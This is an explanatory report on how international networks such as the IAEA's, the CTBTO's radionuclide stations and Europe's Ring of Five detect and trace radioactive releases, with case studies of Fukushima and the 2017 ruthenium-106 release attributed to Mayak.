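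The IAEA has used these readings twice in the past 18 months to assess events in Iran. On 27 June 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, it reported that radiation levels in the Gulf region were normal. Its director general, Rafael Mariano Grossi, said in *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) that the network would have detected an important release from a damaged power reactor. Iran's power reactor is at Bushehr, on the coast opposite several Gulf states, so his claim is reasonable for a large release blown across the water, but less certain for one blown inland. For conditions at the struck sites, the agency relied on Iran's regulator, which had reported no increase in radiation outside them.

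During new attacks in early March 2026, the IAEA could not reach Iran's regulator, according to *IAEA no elevated radiation in countries around Iran* (2026), a notice from the Dutch nuclear authority ANVS. It still had readings from the countries around Iran. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Special Session of the Board of Governors* (2026), Grossi said that the regional monitoring network was on alert and that radiation levels were normal. Those readings did not depend on the Iranian government, and they were good evidence that no heavy fallout had reached the reporting stations. They were of very little use for checking Iran's enrichment plants, because uranium gives off only weak gamma radiation. Even a serious leak there would probably have left every dose-rate station abroad at its normal level.

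## The test-ban treaty's radionuclide stations, from 1996 to Fukushima

The dose rates that countries share through EURDEP and IRMIS seldom change when a release is small or far away. Air samplers are much more sensitive, and the only worldwide network of them exists because of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The treaty cannot come into force until all 44 listed countries ratify it, and by August 2025 only 35 had, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The United States, China and India have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

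The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, is preparing for the treaty to take effect. Its 187 member states pay for the International Monitoring System, which already operates provisionally. Members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so for now they depend heavily on the system's measurements.

### Why a network for explosions detects accidents

Most of the network's stations detect the shock from an explosion, using seismometers, underwater microphones and sensors for very low-frequency sound. They can locate an explosion but cannot reliably show that it was nuclear. Only radioactive debris can do that, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*, so the treaty also provides for 80 stations that sample the air for it.

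Bombs and reactors both split uranium or plutonium and produce many of the same fragments, including iodine-131, caesium-137 and xenon-133. A sampler that can detect a small explosion from thousands of kilometres away can therefore also detect a serious reactor accident. Mason, Bohner and Williams described the developing network in 1998 and listed radiological emergencies among its possible uses.

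The network's designers wanted a 90% chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere within ten days, according to Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou (2011) in *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 times as powerful. All 80 stations, supported by 16 laboratories, collect particles. Forty of them are also meant to measure noble gases, mainly xenon, and members could extend this to all 80 once the treaty is in force. The network can detect much smaller releases than it was designed to detect. Modelling suggests that if the release were a thousand times smaller, the network would still have roughly a 75% chance of detecting the iodine-131 and a 45% chance of detecting the xenon-133.

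If the 80 stations were evenly spaced, each would cover more than six million square kilometres, an area about two-thirds the size of the United States. Such a sparse network can work because a plume spreads out as it travels. But the plume may take days or weeks to reach a station, so the network can do little to warn people near an accident.

At the end of 2025, 73 of the 80 stations were certified as meeting the CTBTO's technical standards, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). None of the other seven was under construction. Of the 40 planned noble gas systems, 32 were in place and 26 were certified. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were also certified. Certified stations still break down or lose power. In 2024, data availability was about 96% for the particle samplers and 87% for the noble gas systems.

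### One sample, from filter to report

A station pumps 900 to 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter for 24 hours, so one sample represents about 23,000 cubic metres. The filter then sits for another 24 hours, because natural radioactivity from radon would make faint peaks from other radionuclides hard to see on a fresh filter. The lead-214 and bismuth-214 that cause false peaks at dose-rate stations disappear within hours. Lead-212, which comes from a different isotope of radon, has a half-life of nearly 11 hours, so about a fifth remains after a day.

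A germanium detector at the station then measures the filter during the third 24-hour period. The station sends a preliminary spectrum to Vienna every two hours, so the first results arrive about 50 hours after sampling began and the full spectrum after 72. The detection limit for caesium-137 is between one and five millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre. At the lower limit, a filter that caught every particle would hold about 0.023 Bq of caesium-137, and about 2,000 nuclei would decay during the measurement.

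In Vienna, software identifies the peaks in each spectrum and produces an automatic report. An analyst then checks every peak, explains any change to the automatic result, and issues a reviewed report. One check uses beryllium-7, which cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. Analysts know how much of it each station usually records, so an unusual value suggests an equipment fault.

The CTBTO sorts samples into five levels. Samples at levels 1 and 2 contain only natural radionuclides. A level 3 sample contains artificial radionuclides that the station often records, such as emissions from hospitals and power plants or, at some European stations, traces of Chernobyl. A level 4 sample contains one fission product that is unusual for the station, and a level 5 sample contains several. Level 5 samples also go to two of the laboratories for more thorough analysis, which can take seven days.

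The levels show how unusual a sample is, but not how dangerous it is or whether it came from a bomb or a reactor. The CTBTO provides the measurements and leaves its members to decide what happened.

### Xenon and its confusing background

Rock around an underground explosion can trap nearly all the particles while xenon seeps out through cracks. Xenon can also escape from a damaged reactor whose containment and filters hold back most of the iodine and caesium. A noble gas system extracts xenon from the air with activated charcoal and measures four forms: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. (The "m" means the nucleus has extra energy.) Their half-lives range from nine hours to twelve days, so they do not build up in the atmosphere as caesium-137 can in soil. Results are available 31 to 48 hours after sampling begins.

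Xenon also escapes during normal operations. Reactors release a little, and plants that make medical isotopes can release much more. The background level at the CTBTO's stations can approach a thousandth of a becquerel per cubic metre, about five times the detection limit Stoehlker and colleagues give for xenon-133. A small accident could easily go unnoticed against this background.

Analysts compare the proportions of the four forms of xenon. Xenon from a power reactor usually comes from fuel that has been in use for months or years, so it contains relatively little of the short-lived forms. Xenon from an explosion contains much more of them at first. But isotope producers irradiate uranium for only a few days and dissolve it soon afterwards, so their xenon can closely resemble that of an explosion. The Takasaki station in Japan detects xenon so often that the CTBTO has placed three mobile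 systems elsewhere in the country to help find the sources. The third began operating in Fukuoka in January 2025.

A modest rise in xenon by itself is therefore weak evidence of an accident. The evidence is much stronger if the particle samplers detect iodine-131 and caesium-134 at the same time.

### Fukushima: a plume over the station

The Fukushima Daiichi accident was the network's main test. A tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011, and radioactive releases began the next day. At the time, the CTBTO had 60 certified particle stations, and 24 noble gas systems were sending data. The station nearest the plant was Takasaki, about 200 km to the south-west.

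Accounts differ on when Takasaki first detected the release. CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response* gives 12 March, while the UN study excerpted in CTBTO's *UN report on international response to the Fukushima nuclear emergency* (2022) gives 15 March. The preliminary spectra resolve this. Moring (2021), a specialist at Finland's radiation authority, examined them in *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network*. On 14 and 15 March, the detector was measuring a filter that had collected air on 12 and 13 March. It recorded no fission products for about the first 20 hours, but then iodine and caesium peaks appeared while it was still measuring the same filter. The radioactive material was therefore in the air around the detector, not on the filter. The plume reached Takasaki early on 15 March, Universal Time, but the report gave the filter's earlier collection dates.

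The first e-mail alarm about these peaks reached Moring's office at 05:24. At 06:32, with the data in front of him, he told colleagues that the alarms were false. One of them looked at the automatic report and alerted him again. By 08:01 he had realised that the detection was real and worked out what the detector was measuring.

The plume was also far too strong for equipment built to detect faint traces. Power cuts stopped the detector's cooling, and the station never measured the filter from 14 to 15 March, although handheld meters showed it was the most radioactive of all. The next filter gave a reading of 15 Bq of iodine-131 per cubic metre, more than two million times the detection limit. The xenon level exceeded the measurable range, and leftover xenon affected later readings. The CTBTO had the operator cut the air flow from 900 to 300 cubic metres an hour to limit the contamination.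 A station close to an accident can detect it but measure its size poorly.

Stations farther away gave cleaner results. The CTBTO dates the first detection in eastern Russia to 14 March, though Stoehlker and colleagues put the arrival of iodine-131 at Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky about three days later. The plume reached the west coast of the United States on 16 March and Iceland 12 days after the accident. By about day 15, every working particle station in the northern hemisphere had detected iodine-131, and every noble gas system there had detected xenon-133. Air from the two hemispheres mixes slowly near the equator, so the plume took about four weeks to cross. By 13 April, stations in Australia, Fiji and Papua New Guinea had also detected it. In all, more than 40 stations found material from Fukushima, in about 1,600 samples.

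The CTBTO's forecasters had predicted the plume's path by computing it forward from the plant. They assumed a steady release equal to that of a one-kiloton explosion and ignored rain and radioactive decay, so they could not predict concentrations. Their arrival times were mostly right to within hours, according to an April 2011 account by the CTBTO. This was a good test of the weather modelling, but it was easier than checking on a government that has not reported a release, because everyone knew where and roughly when this one had started. With an undeclared release, analysts have to work backwards from the detections to work out where and when it began.

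### What the samples revealed about the reactors

The mixture of radionuclides would have pointed to a reactor even without an announcement. The best evidence was caesium-134. Fission produces caesium-137 directly, but caesium-134 forms mostly when stable caesium-133, itself a fission product, absorbs a neutron. This takes a long time in a reactor, and a nuclear explosion ends too quickly to produce much of it. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 rises the longer fuel has been in use. At Takasaki it was close to 1, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 after Chernobyl, and it stayed nearly constant for weeks, which suggests that the material kept coming from the same kind of source.

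Analysts found it harder to establish how badly the reactors were damaged. About a week after the tsunami, Lars-Erik De Geer of Sweden's defence research institute said that the data did not indicate a large meltdown. According to Butler's *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, he had found plenty of iodine, caesium and xenon but no high levels of zirconium or barium, which vaporise less easily. But the cores of three reactors had already melted. Stoehlker and colleagues later found traces of zirconium and barium, but concluded that most of the solid material had stayed inside. They took the early detection of tellurium-132 as a sign that the fuel had been hotter than 1,000°C soon after the earthquake. De Geer had correctly described what was in the air and warned that his assessment might change, but an air sample can only show what has escaped, and a melted core can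 keep most of its less volatile contents.

Estimates of the size of the release also differed widely. In KUNC's *Built For Bombs, Sensors Now Track Japan Radiation*, Gerhard Wotawa of Austria's weather service called the daily release comparable to Chernobyl's, based on the CTBTO's measurements and a weather model. Harry Miley, a physicist at a US national laboratory, guessed that it was closer to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American accident in which almost all the iodine and caesium stayed in the plant. The UN's radiation committee later estimated the total at about a tenth of Chernobyl's iodine-131 and a fifth of its caesium-137, which was closer to Wotawa's estimate than to Miley's. Two weeks into the accident, the network could show beyond doubt that a reactor had released radioactive material, but experts using its data still disagreed about how much.

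### Who receives the data

Every member state has equal access to the network's data and reports, which makes it hard for a government to suppress a reading from a station on its own territory. The Takasaki station has a Japanese operator, for example, but its preliminary spectra went to Vienna every two hours and from there to national data centres such as Finland's. A host country can still stop a station from transmitting, and some have apparently done so since 2019.

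All members have equal access to the data, but not all of them can use it. About 120 of the more than 180 members used it in March 2011, according to a CTBTO statement. The others relied on someone else's analysis. Since 2022 a CTBTO programme has helped 17 countries set up or revive a national data centre.

Researchers can apply for free access to specific data under a confidentiality contract. At the end of 2025, 60 people in 13 countries had this access. The public receives only what the CTBTO or a member decides to release.

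In 2011 the CTBTO could not publish its radionuclide data from Fukushima, because its members had never agreed to publication after nuclear accidents. They had agreed to share seismic and underwater data with tsunami warning centres, but only after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and, according to De Geer, years of discussion. Austria decided to publish the radionuclide data anyway. Germany and the Philippines later did the same, according to CJR's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), an article by a former CTBTO press officer.

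The CTBTO also had no arrangement for sending the data to other international organisations. The IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for them on 17 March, two days after the plume reached Takasaki, and the CTBTO then began to share them. The CTBTO did not belong to the committee through which international agencies coordinate their response to nuclear emergencies, and it joined the committee's video conferences on 11 April, after the plume had been round the northern hemisphere. Most of the data in the IAEA's Fukushima database came from the Japanese authorities under the Early Notification Convention, according to World Nuclear News' *Data on Fukushima radiation monitoring*. The IAEA could compare them with the CTBTO's data, but those arrived late and through an improvised arrangement.

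The CTBTO became a formal member of the committee in 2012 and signed an arrangement with the IAEA on nuclear emergencies in June 2016 (CTBTO, 2016). Under the agencies' joint emergency plan, it now provides particle and noble gas data in real time, "including confirmation of no detection". Such a confirmation is stronger evidence than normal readings from dose-rate stations, which would need at least 40 million times as much iodine-131 in the air to register a clear rise. However, it is good evidence only about air that has reached a sampler.

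This arrangement works best once somebody has recognised an emergency. If a government hid an accident, the first sign might be a level 4 or level 5 sample, which analysts in many countries would see at about the same time. Any of their governments could then ask questions or publish the finding.

### Should the data be public?

The first argument for restricting access comes from the treaty. Article II, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the organisation to protect confidential information about members' civil and military activities. Air samples can contain such information; a xenon record, for example, might reveal when an isotope plant or a reactor was operating. Some members want all the data to stay classified, according to De Geer, and the network needs their cooperation because its facilities are in 89 countries. A government might be slower to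 repair its stations if it expected their data to embarrass it in public.

Keeping the data secret is easiest to defend when members suspect a nuclear test. A government that wrongly accused another of a secret test could cause a serious crisis, and a few days of private checking would reduce that risk. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official responsible for disarmament, defended secrecy in such cases but called the release of accident data "a no brainer".

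Supporters of restricted access can also argue that outsiders would misread the data, but that risk is a reason to publish reviewed results with an explanation rather than withhold them. At Takasaki, for example, anyone who took the first report at face value would have put the plume's arrival two days too early, and the report's concentrations were meaningless because the material was not on the filter. The former press officer writes that few reporters can interpret even basic radiation data. Yet hundreds of news outlets cited the CTBTO's data in 2011, and its spokeswoman considered the coverage accurate after her office had spent a lot of time with reporters. She had an interest in saying so, but the article gives no example of harm from the data that Austria and others released.

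Scientists also had practical reasons to want the data. In June 2011 they still did not know why the plume had reached the southern hemisphere so quickly, or whether odd xenon ratios came from the reactors or from badly calibrated equipment (Brumfiel, 2011, *Researchers call for nuclear data release*). The answers would help the CTBTO trace future explosions as well as accidents. Wolfgang Weiss of Germany's BfS wanted researchers outside the network to have the data. Lassina Zerbo, who ran the CTBTO's data centre, said the decision to release it belonged to the countries that pay for the network.

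The case for openness seems stronger for accidents, at least when an analyst has reviewed the results. The present rules leave publication largely to governments, and a government may keep quiet to avoid offending an ally or drawing attention to its own reactors. One willing member can make a detection public, as Austria did, but De Geer called the members' legal right to do so a "grey zone". Japan had also already announced the accident when Austria published its data. Publishing evidence of an accident that another government denied would take more courage, and the member would probably want to be sure of the source first.

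## Tracing undeclared sources from particles in air, 1998 to 2020

The CTBTO's radionuclide stations are far apart, and only a few are in Europe. But European laboratories run many air samplers of their own, and since the 1980s their scientists have alerted each other to unusual results through an informal network called the Ring of Five. Several times they have found radionuclides from an unannounced release and tried to trace the source. The hardest test was the ruthenium-106 that spread over Europe in autumn 2017. Russia denied that any of its plants had released it, so the scientists had to rely mostly on what they could learn from the air.

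### The Ring of Five

China carried out the last nuclear test in the atmosphere in October 1980. As the debris from weapons tests cleared, laboratories could detect much fainter traces from other sources. Artificial radionuclides appeared occasionally over northern Europe from 1983 to 1985, and Swedish and West German scientists began working together to locate the sources, according to the International Union of Radioecology's *Task Groups* page. Colleagues in Finland, Norway and Denmark soon joined them. A scientist who found something unusual telephoned the other laboratories, or their staff at home, and the news was passed around the group.

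The network now uses a mailing list. In 2014 it had about 90 members in 20 countries and no legal status, according to *The European Trace Survey Stations Network for Monitoring Airborne Radioactivity* (Masson, 2014). By 2019 it had laboratories in 22 countries, according to *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues), the main study of the 2017 release. The laboratories' detection limits are typically between 0.1 and 10 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre (μBq/m³), similar to those of the CTBTO's stations.

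IUR describes the network as independent of any government or international authority. The arrangement is independent, but *Ring of Five*, from South East Technological University, points out that the members usually work for national public bodies. A government could tell its own laboratory to keep quiet, but not the laboratories in some twenty other countries, which would probably detect the same plume and might already have received the first e-mail.

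### The alert of October 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in Milan's air at levels of thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre (mBq/m³). Most European laboratories change their weekly filters on Mondays, so others could check theirs at once. Later that day, laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported between 1 and 10 mBq/m³, at least a hundred times their usual detection limits. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues note in *Source Localization of Ruthenium-106 Detections in Autumn 2017 Using Inverse Modelling* that ruthenium-106 has no natural source and no measurable background. Finding it in four countries on one day suggested a large release.

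The Swiss, Austrian and Norwegian authorities published notices by 4 October or soon after, and on 7 October the IAEA asked 43 countries in the region for measurements and possible sources. None reported an accident. On 8 October, six days after the first alert, the German Federal Ministry for the Environment published *Source of the ruthenium-106 detected in Europe probably located in Southern Urals* (2017). A month later, in *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* (2017), France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, more cautiously put the source somewhere between the Volga and the Urals and said that the data could not show the exact point.

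Masson and colleagues eventually assembled more than 1,120 measurements of air and about 200 of material on the ground, from about 330 places. They also used some CTBTO results under a confidentiality contract. The dose-rate networks had not detected the plume.

### What kind of source

The filters contained almost nothing artificial except ruthenium. Laboratories checked them for other gamma emitters and used chemical separation to look for plutonium, americium, curium and strontium-90, but found no unusual traces. Masson and colleagues ruled out a damaged reactor as the source because it would have released many other fission products, including iodine and caesium.

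Reprocessing can release ruthenium by itself. The ruthenium forms a volatile compound, ruthenium tetroxide, which boils at about 40°C and can escape as a gas while most other fission products stay in the acid. Outside, the gas would soon react with dust and turn into particles that a filter can catch.

Doctors treat eye tumours with ruthenium-106 sources that each contain less than 10 million becquerels. The best-known estimate of the release is 250 terabecquerels (TBq, trillions of becquerels), the amount in at least 25 million of these sources. That much ruthenium-106 weighs only about two grams.

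Russian officials suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. Space agencies had no record of a missing satellite, and a satellite that broke up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground. On 2 October the Sonnblick observatory in the Austrian Alps, at 3,105 metres, recorded 0.17 mBq/m³, while Klagenfurt in the valley recorded 4.9. Masson and colleagues also cite the lack of ruthenium on the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, but the nearest low-altitude station found none either, so the plume may have missed the area. Their best evidence against a satellite is ruthenium-103, which a few laboratories found in minute amounts. It has a half-life of 39.3 days, so less than a hundred-millionth of it would have been left after three years in orbit.

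### Following the air back

To calculate a backward trajectory, an analyst uses archived weather data to move an imaginary parcel of air from the station back along the wind, step by step. Masson and colleagues did this for Zimnicea, a Romanian town on the Danube that recorded 176 mBq/m³ on 30 September, the highest level in Europe. The air had come from Russia across Ukraine. Around 25 September, two of the trajectories passed at a height of about 500 metres close to Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses used fuel.

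This is weak evidence for Mayak in particular. The other trajectories that day passed farther from the complex, and the two closest ones reached Zimnicea a few hours after its highest sample had ended. Small errors in the wind data grow over five days. The ruthenium could also have entered the air anywhere along a trajectory.

Romania's dense network of samplers, whose filters often covered less than a day, recorded a plume arriving from outside the country. Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns Mayak, raised the possibility of a source in Romania, where the readings were highest. All the stations in eastern Romania detected ruthenium on 29 September. The front then moved west, the eastern stations stopped detecting ruthenium on 1 October, and nobody in Romania reported any after 4 October. The plume was about 600 kilometres wide and must have travelled a long way, because one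 from a nearby plant would still have been narrow.

Romania's short sampling times also explain much of its high readings. Measurements from Prague in *Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017, Part 1*, the study's supporting information, show the effect. A filter that ran for 17 hours gave 57.7 mBq/m³, one that ran for about 82 hours gave 13.1, and one that ran for a full week gave 6.2. Multiplying each concentration by its sampling time gives nearly the same result, around 1,000 mBq/m³ × hours. The three filters had caught the same short plume, but the longer-running ones had diluted it with clean air. Masson and colleagues therefore adjusted every result to a common period:

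adjusted concentration = measured concentration × sampling time ÷ 7 days

After this adjustment, Romania no longer stood out.

Filters with no ruthenium also helped locate the source. If air from a suspected plant would have crossed a station that found nothing, that plant becomes a less likely source. The lower the detection limit, the stronger this evidence is. The laboratory that measured Bordeaux's filters could have detected about 0.3 μBq/m³ and found none. At Mol in Belgium, the daily samples could not have shown concentrations below 500 μBq/m³, so a blank result there is much weaker evidence. Stations in Spain, Portugal, Britain and the Benelux countries also reported no ruthenium, which fits a source far to the east.

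### Place, date and amount

Analysts use inverse modelling to estimate how much material escaped, which a trajectory cannot show, and to refine estimates of the place and date. They simulate releases from many places on many dates and look for those that best reproduce the measurements. Saunier, Quélo and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of a reconstructed source term to meteorological data and deposition scheme*, describe how they did this at IRSN.

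They took an area that stretched roughly from Bucharest to just beyond the Urals, divided it into 336 cells, and treated the centre of each cell as a possible source. For each of these sites, a computer model used weather data to calculate what every station would have recorded if the site had released one unit of ruthenium on a given day. The measurements are then related to the release by

μ = Hσ + ε

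where μ is the list of measured concentrations, H is the table of calculated effects, σ is the unknown amount released each day, and ε is the error. Suppose the model calculates that 1 TBq released on 26 September would have produced 0.2 mBq/m³ at some station, and that station recorded 50. A release of 250 TBq would account for the reading. No single answer fits a thousand readings exactly, so the computer searches for the daily releases that give the smallest total of squared differences between Hσ and μ, without letting any release be negative.

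The team did this for all 336 sites and scored each one by the share of predictions that came within a factor of two of the measured value. The southern Urals scored best, at over 40%, which is reasonable given that the model had to predict the concentration at each station after several days of wind and rain. A wide area from the northern Urals to western Russia scored between 30% and 40%. Saunier and colleagues considered a source elsewhere in Europe very unlikely.

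Each cell measured two degrees by two, which is about 220 kilometres from north to south, so the calculation identified a region. The team then looked for nuclear plants in the best-fitting area and identified only Mayak. Inferring that Mayak was the source is reasonable, but it depends on knowing about every plant that could have released so much ruthenium. The method also cannot find a source outside the grid, which left out most of Siberia.

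The size of the release was much less certain than its location. The team assumed that Mayak was the source and made 16 estimates, using two sets of weather data, four descriptions of how particles reach the ground, and two ways of measuring error. The results ranged from 115 to 581 TBq. The error measure made the most difference. With squared differences, a prediction of 40 against a measurement of 50 adds more error than a prediction of 5 against a measurement of 1, although the second prediction is five times too high. Using logarithms gives more weight to such relative errors. This lowered the estimates by a factor of about three on average and narrowed the best-fitting area to the region around Mayak.

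The estimated date on which most of the ruthenium escaped ranges from 23–24 to 26–27 September, depending on the assumptions. An earlier IRSN study, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, estimates that about 250 TBq escaped, most of it on 26 September. Even the lowest of the 16 estimates of the amount released is over 200 times the ruthenium-106 released by the 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, a Siberian reprocessing plant.

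Inverse modelling is less reliable with fewer measurements. After North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* used 57 xenon observations and found two possible source regions, one around the test site and the other on the China-Mongolia border. It repeated the calculation with many slightly different versions of the weather to show how far errors in the wind data could shift the estimated location. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a faster method that uses a neural network to estimate the location and amount of a sudden release, with a range of likely values for each.

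### Dating the fuel

The two forms of ruthenium also show roughly when the fuel left its reactor. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39.3 days and ruthenium-106 one of 371.8 days. If the ratio of their activities was R₀ when the fuel came out, then after t days it is

R = R₀ × (1/2)^(t/39.3 − t/371.8)

so the ratio halves about every 44 days, and

t ≈ 44 × log₂(R₀/R).

Laboratories measured both forms at about 15 locations and found an average ratio of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The starting ratio depends on the type of reactor and fuel. Masson and colleagues calculated an age of 530 to 590 days for common power-reactor fuels, which corresponds to starting ratios between about 1.2 and 3. A starting ratio of 2 is about 7,400 times the measured average. To fall that far, the ratio must halve nearly 13 times, which takes about 565 days, or a year and a half, though the study rounds the age to two years.

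The result does not depend much on the exact starting ratio, because doubling R₀ adds only 44 days. Fuel that spent a short time in the reactor would start with a higher ratio, so it would be older than this calculation suggests. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, say that such fuel could have cooled for the usual three years or so. The half-lives do not seem to allow that. For uranium-235 fission, using the yields in the supporting information, the highest possible starting ratio is

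(3.1 ÷ 0.41) × (371.8 ÷ 39.3) ≈ 72

which gives an age of about 790 days, or a little over two years.

Fuel this young is unusual at a reprocessing plant. La Hague in France, for example, waits at least four years, because fresher fuel is much more radioactive and harder to handle. One possible reason for using it so early is that Mayak had an order for an intense cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment in Italy. The source had to be very compact, and using fuel that had cooled for two years instead of three would have more than doubled the activity per gram of cerium. Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release. The theory explains the age of the fuel well, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and nobody found cerium-144 on the filters.

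Hopp and colleagues tried to identify the source from stable forms of ruthenium, which do not decay. Fission produces these in proportions that depend on how much uranium and plutonium the fuel has burned. The team measured a few nanograms of ruthenium from a Vienna filter that had run during the 2017 episode, and compared it with ruthenium from four filters that had run at other times between 2015 and 2018. The four filters had natural proportions, from which the 2017 filter differed by tens of percent. The 2017 proportions matched fully used fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of civilian power reactor, mixed with some natural ruthenium. They did not match fuel irradiated to make weapons plutonium.

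Many countries have VVERs, but very few plants reprocess fuel, and Mayak routinely handles fuel from the VVER-440 model. The fingerprint is good evidence that Mayak was the source because it does not depend on the weather calculations. But it comes from a single filter, and it identifies the type of fuel, not where the ruthenium escaped.

### Russia's answer

On 9 October 2017, the regional authorities in Chelyabinsk, where Mayak is, and in neighbouring Sverdlovsk ruled out a release. In October and November, Rosatom denied any incident at its plants. But in late November, Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, published its own measurements showing ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals at the end of September. The level at Argayash, near Mayak, was 986 times that of the previous month, according to DW's *Radioactivity source narrowed down*. There is normally almost no ruthenium-106 in air,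 so a large multiple does not mean the level was dangerous. But these Russian readings supported the German office's own calculations of the release area, according to BfS's *Release of ruthenium-106 in the southern Ural Mountains*.

According to Rosatom, Mayak replied that stations in western Europe and the southern Urals had recorded similar levels at the same time, and that stations in Romania and Slovakia, about 3,000 kilometres away, had recorded extremely high levels. The differences in sampling time explain part of this pattern. A narrow plume can also pass between the stations near its source and then spread until it covers many stations farther away.

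The lack of heavy contamination near the plant is a better argument against Mayak as the source. A deputy director of IBRAE, the nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said that a release from Mayak would have left hundreds of thousands of times the normal level in the surrounding soil. Russian stations within 20 kilometres recorded deposits of up to 343 Bq per square metre. In December 2017 the French group CRIIRAD took eight soil samples around the complex, none closer than about 16 kilometres. Only one, from west-south-west of Mayak, had a raised level, estimated at 580 to 1,200 Bq per square metre. Masson and colleagues accept that this is less than one might expect from a major release. They suggest that so few samples may have missed the main deposit, and that scientists do not know enough about how ruthenium tetroxide settles. Both explanations are plausible,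 but only measurements closer to the plant could test them.

When their study appeared in 2019, Rosatom gave further reasons, reported in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Rosatom said that a release of 250 TBq would have set off alarms at the plant, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees without finding excess exposure. It also said the cerium work in those months had used only a concentrate with barely detectable traces of ruthenium. These points would be strong if outsiders could check them, but Rosatom or other Russian bodies controlled access to nearly all the evidence. The health checks also would not rule out a release through a chimney, which might have exposed the staff very little.

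Outside investigators made little progress in Russia. Greenpeace Russia asked prosecutors for an independent investigation, but the prosecutors declined to make the case a priority, partly because the Russian authorities had not registered any incident. A Russian news outlet had meanwhile published the IAEA's confidential list of measurements and tried to ridicule the German findings.

In December 2017 IBRAE's scientific leader and another senior Russian scientist set up an international commission with members from Russia, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Norway and Britain, according to IBRAE's *Meeting of the International Independent Scientific Commission for investigation of Ru-106 case*. Hopp and colleagues note that at its first meeting, on 31 January 2018, the commission agreed on a release of about 100 TBq. A commission with Russian members thus accepted that there had been a large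 release. IRSN (2018) suggested that the source was an incident at Mayak involving fuel about two years old, while Russia's nuclear regulator said its inspections had found no incident there or at Dimitrovgrad, another nuclear site in the area. The commission asked for more measurements in the Chelyabinsk region.

The commission met again on 11 April and concluded that the data were not sufficient to verify any of the suggested sources (Dalton, 2018, *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). Rosatom gave a different account in 2019, saying the inquiry had found that an accidental release at Mayak was inconsistent with the facts. The European nuclear regulators' group, ENSREG, says that the commission reached no joint conclusion about the source. It had asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer.

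The measurements leave no reasonable doubt that a large release occurred. The inference that it came from the southern Urals is strong because the weather calculations and Russia's own readings agree. Mayak is by far the most likely source, given the type and age of the fuel. But no state or company has admitted responsibility, and samples from other countries cannot show which part of a plant failed or who knew about it. Investigators would need access to the site, its records and its staff to establish that.

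### Four other traces

The outcomes of other cases varied a great deal. In the table, "source named" means that somebody publicly identified a likely source.

| Case | Who detected it first | Source named | What the state admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137, Algeciras, 1998 | A monitor at the steelworks and, separately, laboratories abroad | Within about two weeks | Spain confirmed the accident |
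| Iodine-131, Budapest, 2011 | Laboratories in nearby countries | Six days after the IAEA's first public notice | Hungary confirmed the release |
| Iodine-131, January 2017 | A station in northern Norway | Never | No state reported a source |
| Ruthenium-106, autumn 2017 | A laboratory in Milan | Region after six days, Mayak as a hypothesis within months | Russia reported ruthenium in the Urals but denied an accident |
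| Fission products, June 2020 | Stations around the Baltic | Never | No state reported an event |

At the end of May 1998, a steelworks near Algeciras in southern Spain accidentally melted a caesium-137 source that had arrived with scrap metal. Masson and colleagues put the source at 0.3 to 3 TBq, roughly a hundredth or less of the ruthenium release, yet laboratories in several European countries detected the caesium, and their measurements showed how far it had spread. The company found contaminated dust from its furnace and told Spain's nuclear regulator on 9 June. Its report, rather than the foreign measurements, established where the caesium had come from.

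In November 2011 the IAEA announced that Czech authorities had detected iodine-131 in the air, as had other European countries. On 17 November, after receiving information from Hungary's nuclear regulator, the IAEA named the probable source as a company in Budapest that made medical isotopes. The company had been releasing iodine for about two months, but the total was within its annual limit. Hungary therefore had much less to lose by confirming the release than Russia would have had by admitting a serious accident.

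The iodine-131 detected in January 2017 was harder to trace. The Ring of Five alerted its members, and laboratories from Norway to Spain found it at a few millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre. Iodine-131 by itself gives no isotope ratio from which to estimate the age of a release. It also has many ordinary sources. *Global Observations of Iodine-131 by the International Monitoring System of the CTBTO*, by Kalinowski and Gheddou, attributes most of the CTBTO's iodine-131 detections to normal operations at nuclear facilities close to the stations. Several small releases could have mixed over Europe that winter, and tracing the air back from any one station would not have separated them.

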